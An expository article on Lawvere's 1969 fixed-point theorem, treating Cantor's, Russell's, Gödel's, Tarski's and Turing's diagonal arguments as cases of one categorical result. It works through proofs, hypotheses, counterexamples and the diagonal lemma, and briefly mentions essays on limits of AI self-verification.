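# Lawvere's fixed-point theorem and what it implies about self-verifying formal systems and AI

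## Diagonal arguments from Cantor to Turing, and the vocabulary of categories

Lawvere's fixed-point theorem is a result in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. The American mathematician F. William Lawvere published it in 1969. Suppose the members of a collection A label both the rows and the columns of a table, and the entries come from a collection B. Each row then defines a function from A to B. Lawvere proved that if every function from A to B appears as a row, then every function from B to itself has a fixed point, meaning a member of B that the function maps to itself. It follows that if some function from B to itself has no fixed point, as with the one that swaps true and false, then every such table leaves out at least one function from A to B.

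Several writers have argued from Lawvere's theorem, which concerns tables of functions, or from related results that there are limits on how far mathematical and AI systems can verify themselves. *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, an essay on the entrepreneur Spivack's own website, argues that no sufficiently expressive AI system can correctly certify all nontrivial properties of itself. Another essay on the site, *The Theorem Behind the Twist*, treats the famous limits of logic and computation as cases of Lawvere's theorem. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026), a paper on machines that certify themselves, attributes to Lawvere the fact that a machine with a time limit cannot simulate itself within that limit. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) starts from Gödel's theorem and from results on what algorithms cannot decide,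 and concludes that no algorithm can certify a truly general AI as safe. By contrast, *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that formal systems face no intrinsic logical barrier to verifying their own derivations.

Lawvere's theorem is conditional. Higuchi (2026) stresses in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that anyone who applies it has to identify the table and justify the assumption that its rows include every function. The arguments that Lawvere brought together best show what such a table looks like.

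### Cantor's table

The table E has rows and columns labelled 0, 1 and 2, and each cell contains a zero or a one. The first argument of E gives the row and the second gives the column, so E(1, 2) is the entry in row 1 and column 2.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| row 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| row 2 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

The diagonal, in bold, is 0, 1, 0. Flipping each entry gives 1, 0, 1. This sequence differs from row 0 in column 0, from row 1 in column 1 and from row 2 in column 2, so it is not one of the table's rows.

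Counting also shows that this table is missing a sequence, since there are eight possible sequences and only three rows. But flipping the diagonal doesn't depend on counting, so it also works when the table is infinite. Adding 1, 0, 1 as a fourth row doesn't complete the table. The new row's label adds a fourth column, which lengthens the diagonal, and the flip of the longer diagonal is missing from the larger table. As Higuchi notes, each new row differs from the flipped diagonal at the row's own diagonal entry.

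The diagonal is convenient but not required. In *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, Yanofsky points out that changing one entry in every row is enough, as long as the changes fall in different columns. Flipping row 0 in column 2, row 1 in column 0 and row 2 in column 1 gives 0, 0, 0, which is also missing from the table. Yanofsky asks whether self-reference plays any part in these arguments, and leaves the question open.

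Georg Cantor published the argument in 1891, for infinite sequences of two symbols, m and w. Given any list of such sequences, Cantor, in *On an elementary question in set theory*, builds a new one whose first symbol differs from the first symbol of the first sequence, whose second symbol differs from the second symbol of the second, and so on down the list. Cantor already had a proof that no list contains all the real numbers. The new proof was simpler, and it generalised. Suppose someone could match the numbers z between 0 and 1 with all the functions on that interval that take only the values 0 and 1. The matching would amount to one function of two variables, φ(x, z), and a function that differs from φ(x, x) at every x would escape it. (Cantor lets the second argument pick the function, as Lawvere and Yanofsky do too. Here the first argument always picks the row.)

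In modern terms, Cantor's theorem is that for any set A, no function q from A to the subsets of A reaches every subset. To prove it, let E(a, x) be 1 when x belongs to q(a) and 0 otherwise. Flipping the diagonal values E(x, x) gives the subset D of all x that do not belong to q(x). If D were q(d) for some d, then d would belong to D exactly when it did not. The subsets of a set therefore always outnumber its members, so there is no largest infinite size.

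### Russell, Gödel, Tarski and Turing

Bertrand Russell applied the same step to set membership and found a contradiction in the set theory of the day, apparently in the late spring of 1901, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox*. Let sets label the rows and columns, and let E(a, x) = 1 when x is a member of a. Early set theory assumed that every condition on sets determines a set. The condition "x is not a member of x" therefore determines a set R of all sets that are not members of themselves. Then R is a member of R exactly when it is not. Cantor had assumed a complete table in order to refute it, but early set theory took the complete table as an axiom, so the contradiction meant that the axiom had to be abandoned.

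This reasoning does not depend on sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form as a theorem of pure logic: for any relation F, there is no y such that, for all x, F holds between x and y exactly when it fails between x and x. If F is "is shaved by", the theorem rules out a village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. The usual repair of set theory is the axiom of separation, under which a condition defines a subset of an existing set S. The members of S that are not members of themselves then form a set, and the argument proves only that this set is not a member of S.

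Three more results belong to the same family. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic has a sentence in its own language that it can neither prove nor refute. Alfred Tarski proved in 1933 that no such theory can define, in its own language, which of its sentences are true. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can decide, for every machine, whether that machine will keep printing digits forever. He concluded that no mechanical procedure can decide which formulas of logic are provable.

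Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, called his conclusions "superficially similar" to Gödel's and reached them in a section headed "Application of the diagonal process". Gödel had found a version of Tarski's theorem first, in 1930, while trying to use arithmetic to prove the consistency of analysis. Lawvere (2006), in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, a reprint of the 1969 paper with a new commentary, treats the similarity between all these arguments as well known and proposes that they are special cases of one theorem. The table is explicit in Cantor's and Russell's arguments, but in Gödel's and Tarski's it has to be built from formulas.

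### Formal theories and the coding of formulas

A formal theory has a precisely defined language, a collection of axioms and some rules of inference. A program must be able to tell whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier ones. A program can therefore check any proof, however hard the proof was to find. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and complete if it proves at least one of the two for every sentence. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so it is trivially complete.

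The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the natural numbers with zero, successor ("the next number"), addition and multiplication. Seven axioms define how these work, and on their own they form a weak theory called Robinson arithmetic, or Q. PA adds an induction axiom for every formula with a free variable: if 0 satisfies the formula, and n + 1 satisfies it whenever n does, then all numbers satisfy it. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a program can still recognise each of them.

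PA is about numbers, not formulas or proofs, so Gödel gave every formula a number, a technique now called Gödel numbering. In a toy version, the symbol "0" has the number 1 and the symbol "=" has the number 2, and these numbers are used as exponents of successive primes. The formula 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 gives back the exponents 1, 2, 1 and with them the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas and gets a number in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the details hardly matter provided that a program can translate in both directions. The theory also needs a term to refer to each code number. For 90, that term is the symbol 0 with ninety successor strokes.

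With a coding in place, "p codes a proof of the formula with code n" becomes a relation between two numbers. Arithmetic can express this relation, and even Q proves every true instance of it and refutes every false one. The provability predicate Pr(n) is the formula "some number codes a proof of the formula with code n". For a theory T, the usual formalization of "T is consistent" is Con(T), the arithmetic sentence stating that no number codes a proof in T of 0 = 1.

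People often confuse Gödel's two incompleteness theorems when arguing about self-verification. By the first theorem, any consistent theory T that includes Q has a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes. (Gödel needed an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency, which J. Barkley Rosser removed in 1936.) The undecided sentence can be added to T as a new axiom, so the theorem does not give a truth that is beyond all proof, though the enlarged theory has an undecided sentence of its own.

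The second theorem is that T does not prove the sentence Con(T) if T is consistent and has a little more arithmetic than the first theorem requires. This too is relative to T, and a different theory can prove Con(T). In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA using a principle that PA cannot prove, induction along an ordering longer than that of the natural numbers. Some theories are too weak for either theorem to apply. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition alone, is complete, and a program can decide all its sentences. Tarski proved the same for the elementary theory of the real numbers and for Euclidean geometry.

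Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, more than his first, seems to settle whether a formal system can verify itself, but it does not follow from Lawvere's theorem alone. Lawvere derives the first theorem and adds in an appendix that the second may require a specific relation between formulas and their numbers. Higuchi says more bluntly that renaming the map in Lawvere's basic statement does not produce the second theorem. One can also question, on philosophical grounds, whether Con(T) really expresses that T is consistent, and whether some other sentence might express it and be provable.

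### Categories, with sets as the running example

A category consists of objects and maps between them. A map from X to Y and a map from Y to Z compose to give a map from X to Z. Composition is associative, and every object has an identity map, which leaves any map composed with it unchanged. In the category of sets, the objects are sets and the maps are functions. In other categories, the maps may be restricted to continuous functions, for example, or to computable ones. Lawvere's setting extends Cantor's by allowing such restrictions. Cantor's table had to list every function from A to B, but a table in another category has to list only the permitted maps, of which there may be far fewer.

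A category has no built-in notion of "element", so elements are defined using maps. The object 1 is an object that receives exactly one map from every object. In the category of sets, any one-element set can serve as 1, and a function from it to A picks out an element of A. In any category, a global point of A is a map from 1 to A. In categories other than sets, an object can have few global points or none. For example, there is a category whose objects are sets with a swap, an operation that returns every element to its place when done twice, and whose maps are the functions that respect the swap. In this category, a two-element set whose elements change places under the swap has no global points, because a map from 1 would have to pick an element that stays put.

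The product A × B is, for sets, the set of pairs (a, b), with two projections that return the first and the second member. The general definition uses only maps. Whenever an object X has a map u to A and a map v to B, there is exactly one map from X to A × B whose projections are u and v. Let both u and v be the identity on A, and the result is the diagonal map from A to A × A, which sends x to (x, x). Cantor's construction is now a composite of three maps:

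A → A × A → B → B

The first arrow is the diagonal map, the second is the table E, and the third is the flip. In the table above, these arrows send the label 2 to (2, 2), then to 0, and then to 1, which is the last entry of the missing sequence.

The exponential B^A is the object that collects the maps from A to B. For sets, it is the set of all functions from A to B. The notation matches the number of functions, since three labels and two values give 2³ = 8. The exponential comes with an evaluation map from B^A × A to B, which takes a function and an argument and returns the value. For example, evaluating the function 011 at the label 2 gives 1. The defining property of an exponential is that every map from X × A to B corresponds to exactly one map from X to B^A, from which evaluation recovers the original. Programmers call converting the first map into the second currying. When X is 1,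 currying turns each map from A to B into a global point of B^A. When X is A, it turns the table E into a map from A to B^A that sends each label to its row, so 0 goes to 011, 1 to 110 and 2 to 010.

A category is cartesian closed if it has an object 1 and if every two objects have a product and an exponential. Sets and finite sets each form such a category, but topological spaces with continuous maps do not, because some of the exponentials are missing. In a cartesian closed category there is always an object B^A that represents the maps from A to B, but Higuchi stresses that there need not be a table that lists them all. For example, the three-row table gives a map from A to B^A that reaches only three of the eight functions.

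Exponentials are not necessary. Lawvere remarks that Russell's paradox needs only products, because the membership relation is already a map from A × A to the truth values, so we don't have to form the set of all functions on the universe of sets. He still considered cartesian closed categories the natural setting, because to call such a map "surjective" we must first think of it as a family of maps, one for each row.

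## Lawvere's fixed-point theorem of 1969: statement, proof and hypotheses

Cantor flipped each entry on the diagonal of a table to get a sequence that matches no row. Lawvere instead assumed that the rows include every permitted map and derived a property of B.

To state the assumption for any category, let a and x be global points of A. They form a global point (a, x) of A × A, which the table E sends to a global point E(a, x) of B. Row a represents a map f from A to B if E(a, x) = f(x) for every global point x of A. The representation hypothesis is that every map from A to B has a row that represents it. When the hypothesis holds, Lawvere calls the curried table, a map from A to B^A, weakly point-surjective.

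The theorem is that if a cartesian closed category has a weakly point-surjective map from an object A to B^A, then every map g from B to B has a fixed point, meaning a global point b of B such that g(b) = b.

### The proof and its contrapositive

Let g be any map from B to B.

1. Form the map h from A to B with h(x) = g(E(x, x)). It is Cantor's composite A → A × A → B → B, with g in place of the flip. A category contains all composites of its maps, so h is one of the maps that the rows must represent.
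2. By the representation hypothesis, some row a represents h. So E(a, x) = h(x) for every global point x of A.
3. The label a is itself a global point of A, so x can be a. This gives E(a, a) = h(a).
4. By the definition of h, h(a) = g(E(a, a)).
5. Hence E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)), so E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) point out in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* that the proof is constructive. It evaluates the map h at a in two ways, first from its row and then from its definition, and anyone who knows which row represents h can read the fixed point off the table. The entries in the table below come from B = {0, 1, 2}, and the map g swaps 0 and 1 and leaves 2 unchanged.

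| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 0 | **0** | 1 | 2 |
| row 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| row 2 | 1 | 0 | **2** |

The diagonal is 0, 1, 2. Applying g to each entry gives 1, 0, 2, which is row 2. The fixed point should therefore be the entry in row 2, column 2. That entry is 2, and g maps it to itself.

This table has rows for only 3 of the 27 functions from A to B, so it does not satisfy the representation hypothesis. The proof still works because it uses only the row for h. Yanofsky remarks that the theorem's hypothesis is stronger than its proof requires, and *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (Roberts, 2021) restates the theorem for a single row. If some a satisfies E(a, x) = g(E(x, x)) for every x, then E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

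The hypothesis can be weakened further. Abramsky and Zvesper, citing Soto-Andrade and Varela's *Self-reference and fixed points* (1984), require only that each map f agree with some row a in column a, so that E(a, a) = f(a). When f is h, this condition is E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)), which is already the theorem's conclusion. Nearly all the work in an application is therefore in showing that h has such a row.

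If g has no fixed point, no row can represent h, since such a row would give g a fixed point. Lawvere states this as a corollary: if B has a map to itself with no fixed point, no object A has a weakly point-surjective map to B^A. The diagonal argument, in Lawvere's words, is "just the contrapositive" of the theorem, and Cantor's theorem is the case where B is {0, 1} and g swaps 0 and 1. The argument also identifies a missing map, h. For example, if g instead sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0 in the table above, it moves every element and turns the diagonal into 1, 2, 0, which is not a row.

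### Which tables list every map

The object B^A can exist without a table that lists every map, and then a map from B to itself may have no fixed point. Higuchi illustrates this with exclusive or, where A and B are both {0, 1} and E(a, x) is 1 when a and x differ and 0 when they are equal.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| row 0 | **0** | 1 |
| row 1 | 1 | **0** |

Row 0 is the identity function and row 1 is the swap. The two constant functions have no row. The swap has no fixed point, even though sets form a cartesian closed category. The diagonal is 0, 0, and flipping it gives 1, 1, one of the missing constants. The table also shows that the hypothesis, though sufficient, is not necessary. If g sends both elements to 0, then h is 0, 0, the other missing constant, but g still has the fixed point 0.

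In the category of sets, the representation hypothesis holds only when B has exactly one element, so choosing a different table would not help. If B has two different elements p and q, let g map p to q and every other element of B to p. Then g has no fixed point, so by the corollary no table of any size lists every function from A to B. If B is empty, the hypothesis also fails, because the only map from B to itself has no fixed point. If B has one element, there is only one function from A to B, and a table with a single row lists it.

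For sets, then, the theorem gives fixed points only for the identity map on a one-element set. Yanofsky, who presents the subject entirely in terms of sets, acknowledges this difficulty. In the positive applications, the objects carry extra structure and the category includes only maps that preserve it, so maps like the g just described may not be available. Models of the untyped lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, satisfy the hypothesis with a B of more than one element.

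However, even if every map from an object to itself has a fixed point, it does not follow that a complete table exists. Every continuous map from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, but the usual reason is Brouwer's theorem. *Brouwer fixed point theorem as a corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020) derives Brouwer's theorem from a generalised form of Lawvere's.

### Agreement at points

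The representation hypothesis requires a row to match f at every global point of A. A stronger condition, which Lawvere calls point-surjectivity, requires the row to equal f as a map. The two conditions are equivalent for sets, because functions that agree at every element are equal. In other categories, a row can match f at every global point but differ from f as a map.

Higuchi illustrates the gap with an action of the two-element group, that is, a set with a swap. Let U be the two-element set from the earlier example, which has no global points because the swap exchanges its elements. Any two maps from U to the same object then agree at all global points, because U has none. Yet the identity on U and the map that exchanges its two elements are different maps.

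U cannot serve as A because it has no global point, and A needs at least one to label the row for the diagonal map, which sends x to E(x, x). Adding an element p that the swap fixes provides one. Let A and B both be {p, u, v}, where the swap exchanges u and v. A map that respects the swap must send p to p, the only fixed element. It can send u to any of the three elements, and its value at u determines its value at v. There are therefore three maps from A to B. No table from A × A to B is point-surjective, because A has only one global point and so only one row label. Every such table is weakly point-surjective, because its one labelled row and all three maps send p to p, and p is the only global point. The theorem's conclusion also holds, since every permitted map from B to B fixes p.

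B has three elements here but only one global point, so for the theorem's purposes it behaves like a one-element set. Roberts proves that this is typical. Lawvere's theorem involves only global points, and it is unaffected if we identify any two maps that agree at all of them. This turns the objects into sets with structure and the maps into functions between them. Yanofsky's treatment, which uses sets and structure-preserving functions, is therefore as general as Lawvere's.

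*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) adds a third condition, the strongest of the three. A map r from A to B^A is a retraction if the category contains a map s from B^A back to A such that r(s(f)) = f for every f. The map s assigns a row label to each function. Every retraction is point-surjective, and every point-surjective map to B^A is weakly point-surjective.

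Category theory also has a general substitute for surjections, the epimorphism. A map is an epimorphism if any two different maps out of its target still differ when composed with it. Lawvere's theorem requires more than this. *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, an entry in nLab, an online encyclopedia of category theory, gives an example. Let A be the natural numbers and B a circle, and let the permitted maps be the continuous ones between suitable spaces. A row is then a sequence of points on the circle. We can choose countably many rows so that, for any sequence, any n and any tolerance, some row matches the first n entries of the sequence to within the tolerance. The resulting map from A to B^A is an epimorphism, because continuous maps between these spaces that agree on all the rows agree everywhere. But a half-turn of the circle has no fixed point. Turning each diagonal entry by half a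 turn gives a sequence that differs from every row, so the map does not satisfy the theorem's hypothesis, even though its rows come arbitrarily close to every sequence.

### Fewer assumptions: products, and then only duplication

None of the five steps of the proof uses B^A, so Lawvere gives a second version for any category with finite products. Such a category cannot contain both a fixed-point-free map from B to B and a table E from A × A to B whose rows represent every map from A to B. Lawvere first derives this by embedding the category in a larger, cartesian closed one, then calls the derivation "somewhat ridiculous", since the direct proof is just as simple.

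Roberts re-examined the proof to see which properties of products it uses. The proof needs a way to form pairs and a way to duplicate an input, and duplicating a point must give the pair of that point with itself. It does not need projections, which discard one member of a pair, or rebracketing, which makes (A × B) × C and A × (B × C) interchangeable. It also does not need the object 1, the product of no objects, because any fixed object can replace it as the source of points.

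These weaker hypotheses cover examples that Lawvere's version does not cover directly. One example uses countably infinite sets and permits only finite-to-one functions, which take each value at only finitely many inputs. The projections from A × A to A are not finite-to-one, because infinitely many pairs have the same first member, so A × A is not a categorical product here. Duplication is still permitted, because it sends different inputs to different pairs. Given a finite-to-one table E from A × A to the natural numbers, the function that sends x to E(x, x) + 1 is also finite-to-one, and it differs from row x at input x for every x in A. So no finite-to-one table lists all the finite-to-one functions from A to the natural numbers.

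Logicians similarly classify how a proof may use its premises. Weakening lets a proof ignore a premise, exchange lets it reorder premises, and contraction lets it use a premise twice. Roberts's setting corresponds to a logic with contraction but without weakening or exchange. Something similar is true of programs. Raymond Smullyan asked whether composition and duplication alone suffice to build a fixed-point combinator, an expression f such that f(x) is a fixed point of x for every x. Richard Statman found one that uses only these two.

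*The No Barber Principle* (2026) lists five steps at which one could intervene to avoid the paradox, and favours removing copying, partly because it never appears as an explicit rule and products supply it automatically. In the barber's case, the construction uses one copy of a villager to find the rule that governs that villager's shaving, and another as the input to that rule. Linear logic already restricts copying to specially marked premises, which blocks the argument for all other premises. But blocking the argument does not by itself produce a table that represents every map.

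The theorem supplies a fixed point for each g separately. Roberts found that exponentials do matter for obtaining a single map from B^B to B that sends every g to one of its fixed points. For this result, Roberts also assumes that a map in the category picks out the row for h when given g.

### The converse

If a complete table exists, every map from B to B has a fixed point. Soto-Andrade and Varela investigated the converse. Its simplest form would be that if every map from B to B has a fixed point, then some object A has a table whose rows represent all the maps from A to B.

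This is false for partially ordered sets with order-preserving maps. Let B be the set {0, 1} with 0 ≤ 1. The order-preserving maps from B to itself are the identity and the two constants, and all three have fixed points. (The swap reverses the order, so it is excluded.) But Trimble proves in *Cantor's theorem for posets* that no partially ordered set A has an order-preserving map onto B^A. Cantor's conclusion therefore holds here, but Lawvere's corollary cannot prove it, because the corollary needs a map from B to itself with no fixed point.

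Soto-Andrade and Varela conjecture that any structure with the fixed-point property is a retract of a reflexive domain and inherits the property from it. A reflexive domain is, roughly, an object D whose points represent every map from D to D. B is a retract of D if there are maps s from B to D and r from D to B such that r(s(b)) = b for every b, so D contains a copy of B and r collapses D onto it. If g is any map from B to B, then the map sending x to s(g(r(x))) goes from D to D, so by Lawvere's theorem it has a fixed point d. Applying r to both sides of d = s(g(r(d))) gives r(d) = g(r(d)), so r(d) is a fixed point of g.

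They proved the conjecture for chain-complete partial orders, in which every chain has a least upper bound, with continuous maps, which preserve those bounds. The plain converse also follows in that category. Let E be the table that represents every map from D to D. For any map f from D to B, some row a of E represents the map that sends x to s(f(x)), so r(E(a, x)) = r(s(f(x))) = f(x). Composing E with r therefore gives a table that represents every map from D to B.

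Let B be the order 0 ≤ 1. B is chain-complete, so it has a complete table when maps must be continuous. By Trimble's theorem, it has none when maps need only preserve order. B has the same three maps to itself in both categories, but fewer maps from the larger object to B are allowed when they must be continuous. Whether a complete table exists therefore depends on the whole class of permitted maps, not on B alone.

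### Beliefs about beliefs

Abramsky and Zvesper extended the theorem from maps to relations to explain a paradox in game theory that Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler published in 2006. Two players, Ann and Bob, each have a set of possible states of mind. In each state, a player regards certain states of the other player as possible. The player believes a property if all of those states have it, and assumes the property if they are also the only states that have it.

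Suppose that for every property P of Ann's states, Ann has a state s in which she believes that Bob assumes P and regards at least one of Bob's states as possible. Let the rows and columns of a table both be Ann's states, and let E(s, x) be true if, in state s, Ann regards as possible some state of Bob's in which Bob regards x as possible. When s is the state for P, Bob regards as possible exactly the states with property P in every state of his that Ann regards as possible. So E(s, x) is true exactly when x has P, and row s represents P. This holds for every P, so the table satisfies the representation hypothesis and every operation on truth values must have a fixed point, but negation has none. Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that no model of the players' beliefs can contain such a state for every property that first-order logic can define in the model.

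Composing the two players' relations reduces the two-person paradox to Lawvere's argument about a single table. Abramsky and Zvesper extend the reduction to longer chains, in which Ann believes that Bob believes that a third player assumes something. Their version works with properties directly, so the category doesn't need an object of truth values to serve as B. The paradox can be avoided in a familiar way, by removing negation from the language. The operations the language can express then all preserve the order of the truth values, and such operations have fixed points whenever the truth values form a complete lattice. Brandenburger and Keisler constructed a model that supplies the required states for a negation-free language.

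### Lawvere's aim

Lawvere presented the theorem at a conference in Seattle in 1968. In the 2006 commentary, he wrote that his original aim was "to demystify" Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Tarski's theory of truth by deriving both from very simple algebra. He thought many people had struggled to understand how Russell could rename a theorem of Cantor's a "paradox", or why so many called Gödel's theorem the most significant result of the twentieth century. He wrote that scientists had always suspected this publicity concealed an agenda for putting belief back in the place of science, and that by Gödel's centenary the organised attempts to use Gödel's work in this way had become explicit, though he did not identify who was making them. Lawvere gave the same explanation in a 2007 interview, which nLab reproduces.

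The mathematician Mikhail Gromov, whom Roberts quotes, gave an independent treatment in which Gödel's theorem is an obvious special case of Lawvere's. Gromov called the proof childishly simple but held that this does not make the theorem less important.

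## How Lawvere derived the limits on truth and provability

Lawvere applies the fixed-point theorem to a formal theory T by turning T into a category, called the Lindenbaum category of T. It has an object A for whatever T is about (numbers, if T is PA), an object 2 for truth values, and their finite products. A map from A to 2 is a formula with one free variable, and a map from A × A to 2 is a formula with two. Formulas that T proves equivalent count as the same map. Composition is substitution, so composing a constant a with a formula φ gives the sentence φ(a).

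A global point of A is a constant term, such as a numeral, and terms that T proves equal count as one point. PA proves every constant term equal to a numeral, so for PA the points of A are the natural numbers. A global point of 2 is a class of provably equivalent sentences. Any two sentences provable in T are provably equivalent, so the provable sentences form a single point, *true*. Likewise, the sentences that T refutes form the point *false*. If T is inconsistent, these points coincide and 2 has only one point. If T is consistent, 2 has exactly two points when T is complete, and the undecided sentences form further points when it is incomplete.

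Negation is a map from 2 to 2. A fixed point of negation would be a sentence that T proves equivalent to its own negation, and T could derive a contradiction from that equivalence. So if T is consistent, negation has no fixed point.

Two formulas can agree at every global point of A and still be different maps. An example is the pair "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA" and "x = x". If PA is consistent, it proves both formulas for each numeral, because a finite calculation shows whether a given number codes such a proof. To prove the formulas equivalent for all x, PA would have to prove Con(PA), and by Gödel's second theorem it does not. Lawvere's weaker form of the representation hypothesis requires agreement only at each numeral.

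### Satisfaction, truth and provability

The table in this application is a formula with two free variables. Satisfaction is definable in T if there is a formula sat such that every formula φ with one free variable has a constant c for which T proves

sat(c, a) if and only if φ(a)

for every constant a. We can think of c as the code of φ, and of sat(c, a) as the statement that a satisfies the formula with code c. This is the representation hypothesis for the table sat, so by the fixed-point theorem negation has a fixed point and T is inconsistent. This is Lawvere's result 3.1. Concretely, if c is the constant for the formula "not sat(x, x)", then T proves that sat(c, c) holds if and only if it does not.

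Truth is a property of whole sentences, so Lawvere needs a way to get from a formula and a constant to the sentence that they form. He assumes a term subst with two variables and a relation Γ between constants and classes of sentences. On the intended reading, d Γ σ means that d is the code of some sentence in the class σ. The assumptions about truth and substitution are then:

1. Substitution is definable: every φ has a constant c such that subst(c, a) Γ φ(a) for every constant a.
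2. Truth is definable: there is a formula Truth such that T proves Truth(d) equivalent to σ whenever d Γ σ.

If both hold, then Truth(subst(c, a)) defines satisfaction, and T is inconsistent. So a consistent theory in which substitution is definable cannot define truth, which is result 3.2. (PA has no term for substitution, because its terms are polynomials. But we can add a symbol for any function that PA can define, and PA will prove the same sentences of its original language as before.)

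For provability, Lawvere asks for less:

3. Provability is representable: there is a formula Pr such that, whenever d Γ σ, T proves Pr(d) if and only if T proves σ.

Result 3.3 is that T is incomplete if it is consistent and conditions 1 and 3 hold. Suppose T is consistent and complete. If T proves σ, it also proves Pr(d), so both are the point *true*. If T does not prove σ, by condition 3 it does not prove Pr(d) either. Since T is complete, it refutes both, so both are the point *false*. In either case Pr(d) and σ are the same point, so Pr defines truth, which contradicts result 3.2.

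This proof is indirect, but an undecided sentence is easy to extract from it. Let c be the constant for the formula "not Pr(subst(x, x))", and let d be subst(c, c). Then d Γ σ, where σ is the sentence "not Pr(d)". If T proved σ, it would also prove Pr(d), by condition 3, and so be inconsistent. If T refuted σ, it would prove Pr(d) and therefore σ, by condition 3, and would also be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes σ.

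### Codes and equivalence classes

Γ is a relation between codes and classes, not a function that gives each class a code, because the sentences in one class have different codes. In the toy coding from earlier, 0 = 0 has the code 90. If the successor symbol S has the number 3, then S0 = S0 has the code 2³ × 3¹ × 5² × 7³ × 11¹ = 2,263,800. PA proves both sentences, so they belong to the same point of 2. But PA proves the formula "z = 90" when z is the first code and refutes it when z is the second.

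Higuchi uses an equation of this kind to show that an operation on codes does not always define an operation on equivalence classes. The operation "put the code of the sentence into the formula α" gives different results for different members of the same class, so in general it is not a map from 2 to 2, and Lawvere's theorem does not apply to it. According to Higuchi, Andrea Vestrucci's *Diagonalization as Computation* (2026) discusses the same problem and works with computable operations on codes.

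Yanofsky's proof of the central lemma about self-reference in arithmetic has this difficulty because it defines both the table and the map g on equivalence classes but computes their values from codes. We can repair the proof by using individual formulas as the table's labels and entries, and requiring the row for h to match h only up to provable equivalence. The fixed-point argument still works because it applies g to one particular sentence, so g doesn't have to send equivalent sentences to equivalent sentences.

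Ikeda (2026), in *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories*, instead builds codes into the category theory. Ikeda assigns codes to formulas as written and requires the category to contain maps that perform substitution on codes. With one further assumption, every property P of codes has a sentence X equivalent to "P holds of the code of X". Ikeda considers Lawvere's theorem effective for negative results such as Tarski's, but doubts that it covers the construction of such sentences.

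### The diagonal lemma

Let ⌜G⌝ be the numeral for the code of the sentence G. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula α(y) with one free variable there is a sentence G such that T proves

G if and only if α(⌜G⌝).

Rudolf Carnap published the first general version in 1934. Yanofsky quotes a paradox of W. V. Quine's that uses the same device in English. Writing the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation" after its own quotation produces a sentence about itself, without using an expression like "this sentence".

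In arithmetic, the numeral for a formula's code does the job of the quotation. Let T be PA or any theory that extends it.

1. Let d(n) be the code of the sentence that results from putting the numeral for n into the formula with code n. If n is not the code of a formula with one free variable, let d(n) be 0. A program can compute d.
2. There is a formula D(x, y) that represents d in T. For each number n, T proves that D(n, y) holds if and only if y = d(n).
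3. Let β(x) be the formula "there is a y such that D(x, y) and α(y)", and let e be the code of β.
4. Let G be the sentence β(e). By the definition of d, the code of G is d(e).
5. By step 2, T proves that G holds if and only if there is a y such that y = d(e) and α(y). Since d(e) is the code of G, this is equivalent to α(⌜G⌝).

The construction is not circular. We write the formula β before we substitute its code, and we never assume that G already exists (*Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness*, 2026).

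Steps 1 and 2 come from arithmetic. Step 1 needs a coding that lets a program carry out substitution, and step 2 needs a theory that can represent the program's results. The remaining steps are Lawvere's argument for a single row. Formulas label the rows, their codes label the columns, and the diagonal entry for a formula is the sentence we get by substituting the formula's code into the formula itself. Each entry in the row for β is provably equivalent to α applied to the code of the diagonal entry in the same column.

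The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Diagonalization* contains a computer-checked version of the lemma that isolates its assumptions. The logic must include intuitionistic first-order logic with numerals, have countably many formulas, and be able to represent the substitution of a formula's own code into that formula. Induction is not required, so PA is stronger than necessary. *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* (2018) proves the lemma for every theory that extends R, which is weaker even than Q, and for every acceptable numbering of the formulas.

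T can prove or refute some of the sentences that the lemma produces. In the toy coding, every formula has an even code because its first symbol contributes at least one factor of 2. If α(y) is "y is even", then T proves α(⌜G⌝) by calculation and therefore proves G. If α(y) is "y is odd", T refutes G.

### Tarski's theorem

Suppose that T has a truth predicate Tr for its own language, so that T proves "Tr(⌜H⌝) if and only if H" for every sentence H. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "not Tr(y)" gives a sentence L, the liar sentence, for which T proves "L if and only if not Tr(⌜L⌝)". But T also proves "L if and only if Tr(⌜L⌝)", so T is inconsistent. The proof uses arithmetic only through the diagonal lemma.

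This version of Tarski's theorem concerns what a theory proves. Another version is that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic. To derive it, let T be the set of all true sentences of arithmetic. T is consistent and extends PA, and the diagonal lemma applies to it even though no program can recognise its axioms. A formula true of exactly the codes of the sentences in T would be a truth predicate for T, which the first version rules out.

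Both versions concern a predicate that covers every sentence of its own language and obeys classical logic. Higuchi notes that they do not rule out a truth predicate that is partial, covers only a restricted language, or belongs to a stronger theory.

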